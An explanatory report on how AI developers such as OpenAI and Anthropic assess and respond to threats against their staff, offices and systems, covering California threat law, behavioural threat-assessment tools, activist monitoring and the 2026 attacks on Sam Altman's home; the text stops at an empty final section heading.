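# How AI developers respond to credible threats against their staff and systems

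## What a credible threat is and who handles it

Developers of advanced AI systems receive threats against their staff, buildings and computer systems, and the larger developers employ people to decide which to take seriously. A threat is credible if the available evidence suggests that someone may have both the intent and the means to carry it out. Most of what is publicly known about how developers handle such threats concerns two San Francisco companies, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models). In its stock-market listing papers, Anthropic acknowledged threats to its employees' safety and attempts to get at confidential information "through physical or digital means" (Lin, 2026, *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*, *Fortune*).

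The threats fall into four kinds:

- Violence against people: threats to or attacks on employees, executives and their families, such as the April 2026 attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.
- Attacks on buildings and data centres: arson, sabotage or forced entry at offices and at the sites that house the computers.
- Intrusion into computer systems: outsiders breaking in over a network, for instance to copy model weights, the numbers learned in training that let whoever holds them run the model.
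- Misuse of access by insiders: theft, spying or sabotage by employees, contractors or others with permission to be there, a suspicion that the hidden recorder at OpenAI raised.

### What "credible" means in law

California law matters most here because both companies have their headquarters in the state. An employer can ask a court for a restraining order on behalf of a threatened employee under section 527.8 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure. WomensLaw's *527.8. Harassment, unlawful violence, or credible threat of violence at workplace* reproduces the full statute, which defines a credible threat of violence as a knowing and willful statement or course of conduct that would make a reasonable person fear for their own or their immediate family's safety, and that serves no legitimate purpose. The speaker need not own a weapon or be able to reach the victim. A series of phone calls and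 emails can qualify, as can following someone home from work.

Longer orders require stronger proof. For a temporary order, which lasts up to 21 days (25 if the court postpones the hearing), the employer needs "reasonable proof" of violence or a credible threat, and of great or irreparable harm to come. For an order of up to three years, the judge must find clear and convincing evidence of the threat. The person under the order may not own or buy a gun while it lasts. The employer must give the threatened employee the chance not to be named in the petition, and the court may not restrain constitutionally protected speech. In *Technology Credit Union v. Rafat*, a dispute between a credit union and one of its members, an appeal court reversed the order because the credit union had not shown a credible threat, according to HRD's *California Court of Appeal reverses workplace violence restraining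 order*.

The criminal statute is much narrower. Section 422 of the California Penal Code (2023) covers threats to commit a crime that would cause death or great bodily injury. The speaker must specifically intend the words as a threat, but need not intend to carry it out, so a bluff can be a crime. The words must be "so unequivocal, unconditional, immediate, and specific" that they convey a serious purpose and an immediate prospect of action, and they must put the victim in sustained and reasonable fear. The state's standard jury instruction, which the law firm Shouse Law Group summarises, adds that the speaker must have meant the threat to reach the victim. Section 422 therefore doesn't cover a sincere plan that someone keeps to himself.

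The First Amendment limits both statutes, because it protects speech other than what courts call "true threats". In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court decided what a prosecutor must prove about the speaker's state of mind. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, opening a new account each time she blocked him. Some envisaged her death. Colorado convicted him because a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, whether or not he understood that. The Supreme Court vacated the judgment. The majority held that whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the person who receives it, but that to punish the speaker the state must also prove recklessness, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threatening violence. The majority accepted that this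 requirement makes some dangerous people harder to prosecute, but considered it justified to keep people from withholding lawful speech for fear of a mistake.

Section 422 already requires more than recklessness, so *Counterman* changes little for a San Francisco prosecutor using it. It matters more for threats prosecuted under looser statutes in other states. For a company's security team, this means an employee can have good reason to fear a message that no prosecutor can take to trial.

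### What it means to security staff and to the companies

Security staff need to estimate what a person will do. Unlike prosecutors, they do not have to prove what the person meant. They usually assess intent (whether the person wants to cause harm), capability (whether they have the weapon, skill or money) and opportunity (whether they can get near the target). The wording of a message is only one piece of evidence, and often a poor one. In its advertisement for a *Protective Intelligence Analyst*, Anthropic asks for someone who can study patterns of concerning behaviour, signs of escalation towards violence and mitigating factors, and use them to decide what happens to each case. The analyst has to judge a person over time, and that judgement can change from week to week.

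The companies use their own phrase, "imminent and credible", for the narrower decision of whether to tell the police about a user. OpenAI has reworded its test more than once. In August 2025, as Al-Sibai reported for *Futurism*, it was "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, has "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Neither text defines "credible". The best clue is in a February 2026 letter to Canada's AI minister from OpenAI's vice president of global policy. O'Leary (2026) wrote that the company had loosened its criteria because someone planning an attack may never tell ChatGPT whom they mean to hurt, how or when. Target, means and timing are close to the intent, capability and opportunity that security analysts assess, except that timing now matters in its own right.

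The letter followed a case in which that weight mattered. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but did not alert the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". Eight months later the user killed eight people (Mother Jones, 2026). A test that requires planning to be both credible and imminent will miss a person who is dangerous for months but shows no sign of acting soon.

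Anthropic normally gives user data to governments only under valid legal process, but it makes an exception for emergencies that may result in "imminent physical harm or death". This rule covers the release of data on request, not when the company should go to the police unasked, so comparisons between the two companies' phrases need caution.

The tests can give very different results for the same message. Suppose a man types this into a chatbot: "I've got my brother's rifle and I know which door your CEO leaves by. One of these days he won't make it to the car." A security analyst would take it seriously immediately, because it names a target, a weapon and a place, and would try to find out whether the brother and the rifle exist. A prosecutor using section 422 would struggle, because the man told a machine, perhaps never meaning the chief executive to hear of it, and "one of these days"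 is hardly immediate. Under the civil statute, the case could go either way. The company might well get its temporary order, then lose at the hearing if the man persuades the judge that he was making a bleak joke. The message gives no date, so whether it counts as "imminent and credible" probably depends on how flexibly the reviewers feel free to apply that test.

Suppose instead that the man has no rifle, lives on another continent, and emails the chief executive directly, writing "tomorrow" instead of "one of these days". The criminal statute fits far better, because a bluff is enough to violate it, but an analyst who learns where he lives will give the case lower priority. Real cases are similarly unclear. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a Claude user to the San Francisco police over a chat in which he claimed to have bought a rifle and to have the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei,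 "in his sights"; he later said he had been joking, according to Lin.

### Who does what

No single department handles all four kinds of threat. Anthropic has described its arrangements in some detail, but mostly in job advertisements, which partly describe the team a company hopes to build.

Anthropic's Global Safety, Intelligence, and Security (GSIS) team handles its physical security. According to *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, an Anthropic advertisement for a manager, the team covers intelligence, protective services, investigations, travel and event security, security operations, health and safety, and crisis management. Its Protective Intelligence group studies particular individuals and groups who may pose a risk to staff, while the new manager's programme covers threats to the organisation as a whole from geopolitical instability, terrorism,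 crime, activism, insider risk and foreign states that target AI companies. Anthropic also runs a security operations centre, where staff receive alerts and start the response.

The word "activism" in that list has drawn criticism. Boguslaw argues in *The American Prospect* that Anthropic is building a system to monitor its political opponents. The article cites a podcast in which Anthropic's security managers described using an early alert about a protest to direct an executive to a hotel's service entrance. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Avoiding a crowd is a mild use of such an alert, and it does not show that analysts open files on peaceful protesters. But the advertisement lists activism with terrorism, and Anthropic has not said publicly how it distinguishes the two.

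Information security defends the computers. The GSIS manager is expected to build relationships with "DnR" and "SecEng", presumably detection and response (which spots and expels intruders) and security engineering (which builds the defences). Insider cases involve several departments, including human resources and legal, because the suspect has a badge, a network account and an employment contract.

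A separate group reviews what users do with the product. Anthropic calls its version the Threat Intelligence team, a confusing name because the team works on misuse of Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes work against hacking, fraud, influence operations and biological misuse, among other harms, with findings passed to the authorities where appropriate. At OpenAI, automated systems flag conversations, trained reviewers read them in context, and a small share of cases goes on to a deeper investigation against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts advise on the hard cases. These reviewers may be the first to see a user's threat against the company's own staff. They then have to pass it to the team that handles physical security, and a slow handover could lose the time gained by spotting the threat early.

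Lawyers petition for restraining orders, answer government demands for user data and advise on what the company may disclose. Communications staff tell employees and the press what has happened and what to do about it. For example, Boguslaw reports that when the guards who patrol the OpenAI and Anthropic campuses authorised a strike over pay, Anthropic emailed all its staff advising them to work from home.

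Executives decide cases that staff below them cannot settle. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a group of OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police, and company leaders decided that the threshold had not been met, according to Mother Jones. Boards get involved when the cost is large or the person at risk is the chief executive. In 2025, Anthropic's board determined that Dario Amodei, his sister and company president Daniela Amodei, and their families needed enhanced protection, citing security studies and growing media attention. Meta discloses what it spends on protecting Mark Zuckerberg, about $22.5 million for 2025 excluding private flights by Lin's count, but outsiders cannot learn from that figure who judges a threat or how.

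### The common sequence

A threat tends to go through the same five steps whoever handles it: notice, assess, protect, report and review. In the case of the invented message, a classifier (software trained to sort text) flags the chat (notice). A reviewer reads the conversation and an analyst investigates the man who wrote it (assess). The company closes his account, warns the chief executive and changes the car's pick-up point (protect). It then calls the police (report). Afterwards, somebody asks whether the flag came soon enough and whether the criteria were right (review). OpenAI's letter to the Canadian government is a public example of a review. In it, O'Leary wrote that under its revised criteria the company would now refer to the police an account that it had banned in June 2025 but not referred.

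Security engineers call their response to attacks on computer systems "incident response". It consists of detecting an intruder, containing the damage, removing the intruder and recovering the systems. The process is much the same as for other threats, though a regulator sometimes takes the place of the police. The order of the steps can vary in both cases; for example, a guard who sees a man with a petrol can will act without waiting for an assessment.

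### How many threats there are

The most quoted figure comes from the security firm Liferaft, which counted a sevenfold rise in online threats to AI executives and data centres from late February to May 2026. Both Lin and Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026) took the figure from a July *Wall Street Journal* report, and neither article gives the starting or final number of threats or Liferaft's definition of a threat. Liferaft sells threat monitoring to companies, so it benefits when they worry, and its method needs checking before anyone relies on the result. The rise could be from ten posts to seventy, include reposts, or reflect a longer list of search terms. The period also includes the attack on Altman's home, which set off a burst of online comment.

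Two sources that use different methods also found an increase, but they do not confirm its size. In *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), the Soufan Center, a non-profit that studies extremism, combined manual reading with automated collection of anti-AI posts and found a "small but growing" number of violent comments. The most common threat was sabotage of data centres, which suggests that much of Liferaft's combined total may concern buildings rather than people. The Security Executive Council, an industry research group, documented 424 physical incidents targeting executives across all industries worldwide between 2003 and October 2025, with a record level in 2025, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Executive Targeting Reaches Record Levels as Threats Expand Beyond CEOs* (2026). Its data end before Liferaft's begin, so they cannot confirm or refute the sevenfold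 figure.

Counts of threats to AI companies also leave out people who have no security team. The Soufan Center cites researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who expects attackers to turn to local officials as technology executives become harder to reach. On 6 April 2026, days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 bullets into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a local data centre. The shooter left a note that read "no data centers".

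## Finding and assessing threats to staff

Security teams learn of threats from many sources because the people making threats choose how to send them. Employees forward hostile emails, receptionists and guards deal with strangers at the door, and mailroom staff open letters. Analysts search social media and web forums, and reviewers who monitor product use sometimes find threats in users' chats. Outside vendors sell alerts about sudden events near an office or a travelling executive.

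Front-desk guards have the least time to assess a threat. On 15 April 2026, five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee who had swiped a badge. He showed a guard an envelope marked with the name of a senior executive, who he said was "going to be killed", and said he needed to warn someone, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that The Currency carried. The encounter ended without violence. A man who says this could be a witness, deluded, or dangerous himself, and the guard has to allow for all three possibilities while getting him out of the lobby.

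Social media posts are easier to collect but hard to interpret. Moreno-Gama, whom prosecutors charged with attempted murder over the Altman attack, had earlier posted about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", according to The Week's *AI: The backlash turns violent*. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, the alleged killer of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive. Many people make remarks like that without attacking anyone, so the post would have justified looking into its author but not much more.

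AI developers can find threats in users' chats, a source of evidence few other industries have. Anthropic reported threats to the San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026, and five of those threats came from conversations with Claude or the company's support service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). Mother Jones points out that usually only the company can see a chat, whereas anyone can report a worrying post on social media. But more than 9 million people use ChatGPT through business plans whose terms largely keep the content from OpenAI, and an AI specialist told the magazine that such accounts are often a "total blind spot". A chat also contains only what the user chose to type, so it can leave out warning signs such as a relative's fear of the user.

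Anthropic buys alerts from Samdesk, a company that watches public data for signs of breaking events. In Samdesk's *Inside a Modern GSOC*, a webinar about security operations centres, two Anthropic managers discuss how to compare such tools on speed, precision of location and the ratio of useful alerts to noise. One of them, Keon Ellison, has described how an alert helped Anthropic steer an executive around the protest. The organisers had brought the start forward because of a permit problem, and Samdesk gave Anthropic about an hour's notice. Boguslaw quotes Ellison as saying that without that hour, the company's executives would have left their meetings and run into the middle of the protest. The alert was about the protest's time and place, and Ellison doesn't mention in the quoted remarks who was marching.

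### Triage and false alarms

Triage is the first step, in which software or a person decides which messages to examine more closely. Almost no one who sends hostile messages will ever attack anyone, so even good screening produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 hostile messages in a year, and 5 of them come from people who would act. A screen catches 80% of those 5 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,995, producing 4 true alarms and about 200 false ones. Only about 2% of the flagged messages (4 ÷ 204) come from dangerous people. The fifth message from a dangerous person is among the roughly 9,800 that the screen let through.

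The screen is still useful. It raises the chance that a message came from someone dangerous from 1 in 2,000 for any given message to 1 in 51 for a flagged one. That justifies half an hour of an analyst's time per flagged message, and one person can review all 204 in about 100 hours, spread over three weeks. But the chance is far too low to justify calling the police on everyone flagged, since about 200 of the 204 were never going to do anything.

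Adjusting the screen brings only limited improvement. Catching all 5 dangerous people instead of 4 would still leave 200 false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 1% would halve the reviewers' work, but a stricter screen usually misses more of the real cases too. A second review by a person helps more, provided that the person has information the screen lacked, such as whether the writer owns a gun. Someone who merely rereads the message will tend to repeat the screen's mistakes. Suppose the analysts keep 80% of the true alarms and wrongly keep 5% of the false ones. They end up with about 13 cases, of which 3 are real, so the share of real cases rises to roughly one in four. However, the screen and the analysts together miss nearly 2 of the original 5 dangerous people.

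### From the message to the person

The analyst next needs a name, which makes it possible to search court records and other posts. If the threat came through a chatbot, the company often already has the user's name, email address, phone number and billing details. Identifying the sender of an anonymous letter or the owner of a throwaway account takes longer, and the only lead may be a username that the person has used elsewhere. When a user in Oklahoma wrote in a support chat that he would come to Anthropic's office with his pistol, a security employee ran a background check and found a criminal history involving violence. The San Francisco Focal reports that the employee considered the threat credible but noted that Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The assessment drew on two facts that were not in the message: the man's record, which raised the level of concern, and his distance from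 the office, which lowered it.

Behavioural threat assessment uses such facts to reach a judgement about a person. Much of the discipline comes from the National Threat Assessment Center, a research arm of the Secret Service that has worked on the subject since the 1990s and has studied attacks on workplaces as well as on officials and schools (U.S. Secret Service, 2024). The U.S. Secret Service's *Behavioral Threat Assessment Units* (2024) is a guide for local police, but a company can follow most of it. Good Morning America lists the steps: set up a unit, write its protocols, find and process reports of concerning behaviour, gather information, develop ways to manage the risk, and promote a culture of prevention. VOA reports that the guide covers people who cause significant concern but have not broken any law. The FBI's Behavioral Analysis Unit takes a similar approach in its guide, *Making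 Prevention a Reality*.

Practitioners distinguish between making a threat and posing one. A person makes a threat by saying or writing it, and poses one by behaving in ways that suggest movement towards violence, whether or not they contact the target. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* (Guldimann and Meloy, 2020) describes a comparison of 33 terrorist attackers in North America with 23 people who had worried the authorities but been successfully managed. The attackers were less likely to have threatened their target directly. Part of that difference may exist because people who make threats get stopped. Security teams should still take every direct threat seriously, but they should not treat the lack of one as evidence of safety. A team that spends all its time on the angriest emails may miss people who pose a threat without making one.

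Guldimann and Meloy also stress that prevention differs from prediction. Attacks are too rare for anyone to predict accurately who will commit one, so an assessor looks for whatever is pushing a person towards violence and tries to change it, perhaps by involving the family or a psychiatrist. Doctors do something similar in an epidemic when they reduce the risk to vulnerable people without trying to forecast which of them will fall ill.

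For signs of that movement, assessors use a list of eight "warning behaviours":

- Pathway: researching, planning, preparing or carrying out an attack.
- Fixation: a growing preoccupation with a person or cause, while work and social life fall apart.
- Identification: seeing oneself as a warrior, as the heir of earlier attackers or as the agent of a cause.
- Novel aggression: a first act of violence, unrelated to the target, often to test whether one can do it.
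- Energy burst: more frequent or more varied activity connected with the target, usually in the hours, days or weeks before an attack.
- Leakage: telling a third party of an intent to harm the target.
- Last resort: signs of desperation, with a sense that violence is necessary and time is short.
- Directly communicated threat: a threat to the target or to the police.

According to *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, four of these warning behaviors have distinguished attackers from other worrying people in several studies: pathway, identification, energy burst and last resort. The four do not include leakage and direct threats, the two that a company can see most easily.

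The practitioners who spoke to Mother Jones regard violent talk in a long chatbot conversation as a new form of leakage, although the "third party" is a machine. The same conversation can also be pathway behaviour if the user asks how to get round surveillance cameras. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessor in Vancouver, says she sees "facilitated fixation", in which a chatbot gives a person with a grievance both validation and a plan of action within minutes.

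### TRAP-18 and its track record

Assessors often use a structured tool so that they don't overlook anything or rely on a hunch. In its advertisement for a protective intelligence analyst, Anthropic asks for hands-on experience with established methods such as TRAP-18 and WAVR-21. TRAP-18 (the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol) is used to assess people who may commit ideological violence, usually alone, and WAVR-21 (the Workplace Assessment of Violence Risk) is used to assess the risk of violence at work.

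TRAP-18 adds ten longer-standing characteristics to the eight warning behaviours. These include a personal grievance combined with moral outrage, an ideology that justifies violence, rejection by a group the person wanted to join, dependence on an online community, a thwarted career, mental disorder and a history of criminal violence. The assessor marks each item as present or absent. If only longer-standing characteristics are present, the assessor monitors the case and reviews it regularly. A single warning behaviour is enough for active management, which can mean interviewing the person or the family, going through records and making safety plans for home and work. Guldimann and Meloy add that grievance, ideology and hardened thinking together probably justify active management even if nobody has seen a warning behaviour.

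The man in the earlier example told a chatbot about his brother's rifle and the door the chief executive used. He leaked his intent if a chatbot counts as a third party, and he showed pathway behaviour if he learned about the door by watching it. Either leakage or pathway behaviour would put him under active management.

*Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies, published up to the end of 2021, of six such tools, including TRAP-18. It excluded WAVR-21 because that is a workplace tool. Four studies, covering 238 people in total, compared TRAP-18 totals for people who had and had not committed extremist violence. The pooled correlation was 0.62, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, but individual results ranged from 0.21 to 0.82. Well-established tools for other kinds of violence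 reach about 0.4, and the reviewers were right to be suspicious of a figure so much higher. The researchers in all four studies worked backwards from known outcomes, which makes it easy to see warning signs in the people who turned out to be violent. In the study with the best result, only 2 of the 44 people had been violent. TRAP-18 is also a commercial product, and its lead developer is an author of most of the studies that tested it.

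None of the reviewed studies used a tool to assess people and then followed them to see what they did, and none measured how often a tool raises a false alarm about someone who will never attack. The arithmetic above depends most on that false-alarm rate. The reviewers rated 17 of the 20 studies below average in method and none as robust.

The best available statistics on TRAP-18 come from studies that tested it by adding up the items, which MHS's *TRAP-18*, the publisher's sales page, tells users never to do. The assessor is supposed to weigh the items and reach an overall judgement, but none of the studies tested those judgements.

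In one study of 77 cases, raters who had only public information could not score about half of the TRAP-18 items for a typical case, and they had more trouble with the warning behaviours than with the longer-standing characteristics. A corporate analyst, who usually works from public posts and perhaps a chat log, will find outrage and ideology quickly but may never see the preparations. Agreement between assessors also varies. Two researchers who used ERG22+, a British tool of the same type, agreed almost perfectly (0.93 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement). When 33 trained practitioners assessed two cases with it, agreement was only 0.47 on one and 0.59 on the other. Two analysts at the same company could easily reach different decisions about the same person, so it makes sense to have a second person read any file before the company takes serious action based on it.

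Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues conclude that the tools are useful checklists but should not be the only basis for an important security decision. This seems fair, since an analyst can use TRAP-18 as a reminder to check whether the writer has lost his job or bought a gun, but not to estimate how likely he is to attack.

### The case file

Anyone who still causes concern after a first assessment becomes a person of interest, and the security team opens a file. A useful file holds the messages and their dates, the evidence of who wrote them, the warning behaviours seen so far and anything that seems to be keeping the person from acting on a threat, such as a job or a doctor. It also records what the company did and when someone will next review the case. The team needs the dates to spot escalation, because twelve hostile emails in a week mean something different from one a month for a year.

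Anthropic confirmed in July 2026 that it works this way. "We track concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process," it told *The Wall Street Journal* in a statement that Boguslaw quotes, adding that this let it catch escalation early. Anthropic was already tracking some of the people involved in incidents it reported to the police. That is mildly encouraging, but it means little without the total number of people being tracked. If there were 20, the team chose well, but if there were 5,000, it would have been surprising for none of them to turn up in an incident.

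According to the job advertisement, the analyst's duties include sorting concerning messages, investigating the people behind them, watching social media and dark web forums, and briefing the protection team before executives travel. Analysts take turns being on call day and night. Anthropic does not appear to have published its criteria for keeping a case open, passing it on or closing it, or how long it keeps a file. OpenAI has described how it reviews its users' chats but not how it assesses people who threaten its own staff, and Google, Meta and xAI have published no comparable account.

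Before closing a case, the analyst wants to see that the warning behaviours have stopped and that something in the person's life explains why, such as treatment, a new job or a settled dispute. Silence, or a deadline that passes without an attack, is weak evidence that the threat is over. After one user threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters on a particular afternoon, a company analyst told the police the next day that he did not find the threat credible because no attack had occurred. But that showed only that the user had not acted that day, and he or she might still have tried later.

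Banning the user's account is not a reason to close a case either. A ban may make the case harder to follow, because the company can no longer see what the person types. A threat assessor told Mother Jones that people often get round bans, and described one offender who used a chatbot after a ban to write threats, then sent them from at least ten email addresses. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account only after the killings. The team should reopen a closed file if the person sends a new message, opens a new account or is released from custody, so it has to keep enough of the file to recognise the name.

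Even a well-run team can't easily learn from its successes. Guldimann and Meloy point out that an assessor who intervenes will usually never know whether the attack would otherwise have happened. Failures become public, but false alarms look the same as prevented attacks, which pushes security teams towards keeping more files on more people.

### Monitoring activists

In a September 2026 article in *The American Prospect*, Boguslaw attacks that tendency and accuses Anthropic of taking a "pre-crime" approach to its opponents. His evidence is the rerouted executive, a job advertisement that lists activism among the threats to "identify, assess, track, and investigate", and a security manager's remark that the goal was to move from reacting to "proactive and predictive and preventative" work. He argues that a company that tries to predict harm must watch people who have done nothing wrong, including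 peaceful protesters. He also fears that if the government designates AI as critical infrastructure, companies will get more access to federal intelligence and their critics will be labelled extremists.

"Pre-crime" is the *Prospect*'s label. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* traces the idea to Philip K. Dick's *Minority Report*, in which the police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. Anthropic cannot arrest anyone, and the term does not appear in the interview passages that Boguslaw quotes or in Anthropic's advertisements for the protective intelligence analyst and the manager of its wider intelligence programme. But the manager did use the word "predictive", and research on threat assessment cannot support a claim that strong.

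The advertisements allow a milder reading, up to a point. Because Anthropic leaves the study of individuals to its Protective Intelligence group, "activism" in the programme manager's advertisement may only mean forecasting when a march will block the street. The post that Boguslaw found is harder to read this way, because it includes "deep-dive research" on "specific threats, actors, and events", and an actor can be a person. The advertisement for a protective intelligence analyst, whose job is to investigate individuals, is more troubling than either because it covers threats to Anthropic's people, facilities, operations "and reputation", a detail Boguslaw does not mention. A journalist or campaigner can badly damage a company's reputation without endangering anybody. The same advertisement lists familiarity with privacy law as only a "nice to have".

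Companies have good reasons to watch movements that oppose AI. Some attackers come out of political causes. Of 111 lone-actor terrorists in one study that Guldimann and Meloy describe, 30 had acted over a single issue, mostly abortion. In the same study, investigators found signs of preparation in 93% of the plots that the authorities stopped and 72% of those that succeeded. This may mean that looking for such signs helps, though the researchers could not rule out luck. Knowing the time and route of a march also lets a company keep its staff out of a crowd without harming the marchers. Companies also "face significant liability" if they fail to report a threat and a crime follows, according to Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University quoted by Common Dreams. As companies become more hated, he expects them to report too many people.

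Anthropic's closest thing to a reply is its earlier statement to the *Journal*, which refers to tracking "concerning behavior". If the company means that strictly, it has no reason to keep files on peaceful campaigners, but it has not published a rule against doing so.

The law doesn't settle whom a company should assess. The First Amendment restrains governments, so it does not stop a private company from keeping notes on its critics. Legality is also a poor dividing line, because looking up an executive's home address and buying a rifle may both be lawful. If analysts applied TRAP-18 to a protest movement, they could end up monitoring many committed campaigners. Moral outrage, a strong ideology and a busy online community are among the characteristics it lists, and its guidance is to monitor people who show only such characteristics. Even "identification", one of its warning behaviours,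 can include seeing oneself as the agent of a cause. Guldimann and Meloy wrote for professionals who already had grounds to worry about a particular person, so a company needs a rule about whom to assess before it uses the tool.

A reasonable rule would let the company collect information about events, but open a file on a named person only after conduct that points to physical harm, such as stating an intent to hurt someone, preparing an attack, trying to reach an executive at home, or committing violence. The analyst would record the conduct when opening the file, and the file would expire unless the person engaged in new conduct of this kind. For a march, the company would note the time, place and likely size, and delete the record afterwards. A post calling Dario Amodei a danger to humanity would not justify a file, however many people shared it, but a post giving his address with a photograph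 of the gate would. Protesters who chain themselves to an office door may be trespassing, and the company can call the police, but it would have no grounds to treat them as potential attackers.

Some posts would still be hard to judge. Moreno-Gama's remark about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" could be leakage or a bad joke. Under this rule, an analyst could briefly look into which it was, then delete the notes if nothing else turned up. The rule would miss a person who gives no sign of violence before attacking, but a list of everyone who attends protests would not single that person out either. Anthropic could publish a rule like this at little risk, since a would-be attacker gains nothing by learning that the company investigates people who photograph its executives' homes.

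## Protecting people and offices

Once an analyst judges a threat credible, someone has to choose a response, usually without knowing whether the person behind the threat will ever act. Responses range from a phone call to measures that cost millions of dollars a year. Starting with the cheapest makes sense because a security team can put them in place within minutes and drop them if the threat turns out to be empty.

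### The measures and what they cost

Warning the target takes almost no effort. The target learns who made the threat, what that person looks like and whom to call if they turn up, and can pass this on to family, assistants and drivers. But if a security team calls an executive about every hostile email, the executive will soon stop listening.

Changing routes and schedules takes a little more effort. If an executive leaves by a different door at a different hour, it no longer helps someone to know her usual door and time. This doesn't protect her at home, because her house stays in the same place.

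Tighter entry checks affect everybody who works in the building. Guards may compare faces with photographs, make visitors wait for a host, or let people through the door one at a time. Ten extra seconds for each of 1,000 people adds up to nearly three hours of staff time every morning.

A lockdown closes the outer doors and keeps staff inside. It suits a threat from the street but is a bad idea if the dangerous person is already in the building or has started a fire. Sending everyone home protects against both kinds of threat but closes the office for the day. It also moves staff away from the guards and cameras, so it doesn't help against someone who has their home addresses.

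Guards at a home cost far more. Staffing one post day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, or about $263,000 in wages alone at $30 an hour. Few companies would pay that for more than a handful of people.

A restraining order is cheap by comparison because it takes mostly lawyers' time, but the company needs the person's name, evidence and a way to serve the papers. The order gives police grounds to arrest the person for coming near, even if he has done nothing else, but it will not stop someone who is willing to go to prison. Since January 2025, a union has also been able to ask a California court for an order on behalf of an employee it represents. California's statute concerns threats that someone could plausibly carry out at the workplace, so it is poorly suited to an attack on a house.

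### The November 2025 lockdown

Just before 4 a.m. on Friday 21 November 2025, an activist announced on X that he no longer belonged to Stop AI, a protest group. Later that day OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, according to a passage from *The Atlantic* quoted in the forum post *Some key events described in the Atlantic article*. An internal alert had warned that the man was interested in "causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and might have tried to get weapons, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. Wilkins's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat* reports that OpenAI also told staff he had been at its San Francisco premises before.

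Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Office After Activist Threat Raises Alarm* reports that OpenAI's security staff sent employees three photographs of the man. They then told employees that they had found no active threat inside the building but were keeping the precautions in place. They asked people to stay indoors where possible, take off their badges outside and not wear the OpenAI logo. Police sent officers to the area.

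This was a sensible response because the company knew what the man looked like but not where he was. Locked doors protected only the employees inside, and the advice about badges and logos helped protect those who went out. The photographs mattered more than usual because he had been there before and might have known his way around.

OpenAI's speed is hard to judge because there is no public figure for how long it took to alert staff after receiving the information. It is also unclear whether the lockdown prevented anything. The man went missing, *The Atlantic* wrote that his true intentions were impossible to know, and no prosecution appears to have followed.

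### The attacks on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 OpenAI had no such warning, as far as is publicly known. Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, checked into a San Francisco hotel on 6 April. Police later looked for a young woman who had phoned the hotel to ask for a late checkout for him, in case she was an accomplice, as Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported. An FBI agent's sworn statement, Villalobos (2026), in *Criminal Complaint*, gives the prosecution's version of what he did on 10 April, which no jury has yet tested:

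- 3:37 a.m.: He threw a Molotov cocktail (a bottle of fuel with a burning wick) at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate, and he ran off.
- About 5:00 a.m.: He arrived at OpenAI's headquarters and struck the glass doors with a chair. He told the guards who approached him that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside.
- Soon afterwards: San Francisco police arrested him there. He had incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document that listed the names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors.

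The guards at headquarters confronted a man holding kerosene before he could use it. The guards at the house could not have stopped him from throwing a bottle from the street, but the cameras filmed him and the fire injured nobody.

The weak point may have been the time between the two attacks. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) put it at less than an hour, but the times in the complaint are 83 minutes apart. The two sites are about three miles apart. A guard at the house could call the company's security desk in one minute and send a picture from the cameras in perhaps ten, so the guards at headquarters could have been looking out for the suspect well before he arrived. It is not publicly known whether anyone made that call, or who warned the other people on his list. Phoning each of them would have been the simplest measure that morning.

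OpenAI kept its offices open on 10 April, with more guards and police outside, and asked staff not to let anyone follow them through the doors. In November it had locked the building because of a man who was still at large. Staying open in April was reasonable because the suspect was in custody by breakfast time.

Within hours of the attack, Altman published a photograph of his husband and their toddler, writing that he hoped it might dissuade the next attacker. Protection teams normally advise keeping family photographs private.

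At about 1:40 a.m. on 12 April, about 46 hours after the fire, a car drove past the house and came back, and a passenger fired one round towards the property. The guards heard the shot and the cameras caught the number plate, according to a police report described by Complex. Police traced the car and arrested two people. Washington Examiner's *Two suspects arrested for allegedly targeting OpenAI CEO’s home after last attack* reported that they also seized three guns.

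A readable number plate helped more here than another guard would have. But Engadget's *Two suspects have been arrested for allegedly shooting at Sam Altman's house* puts the police response at 2:56 a.m., more than an hour after the shot. The guards may have been slow to call, they may have checked the footage first, or one of the times may be wrong. If the guards did wait, the delay is worth fixing, because a car can travel far in an hour.

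### Where the criminal cases stand

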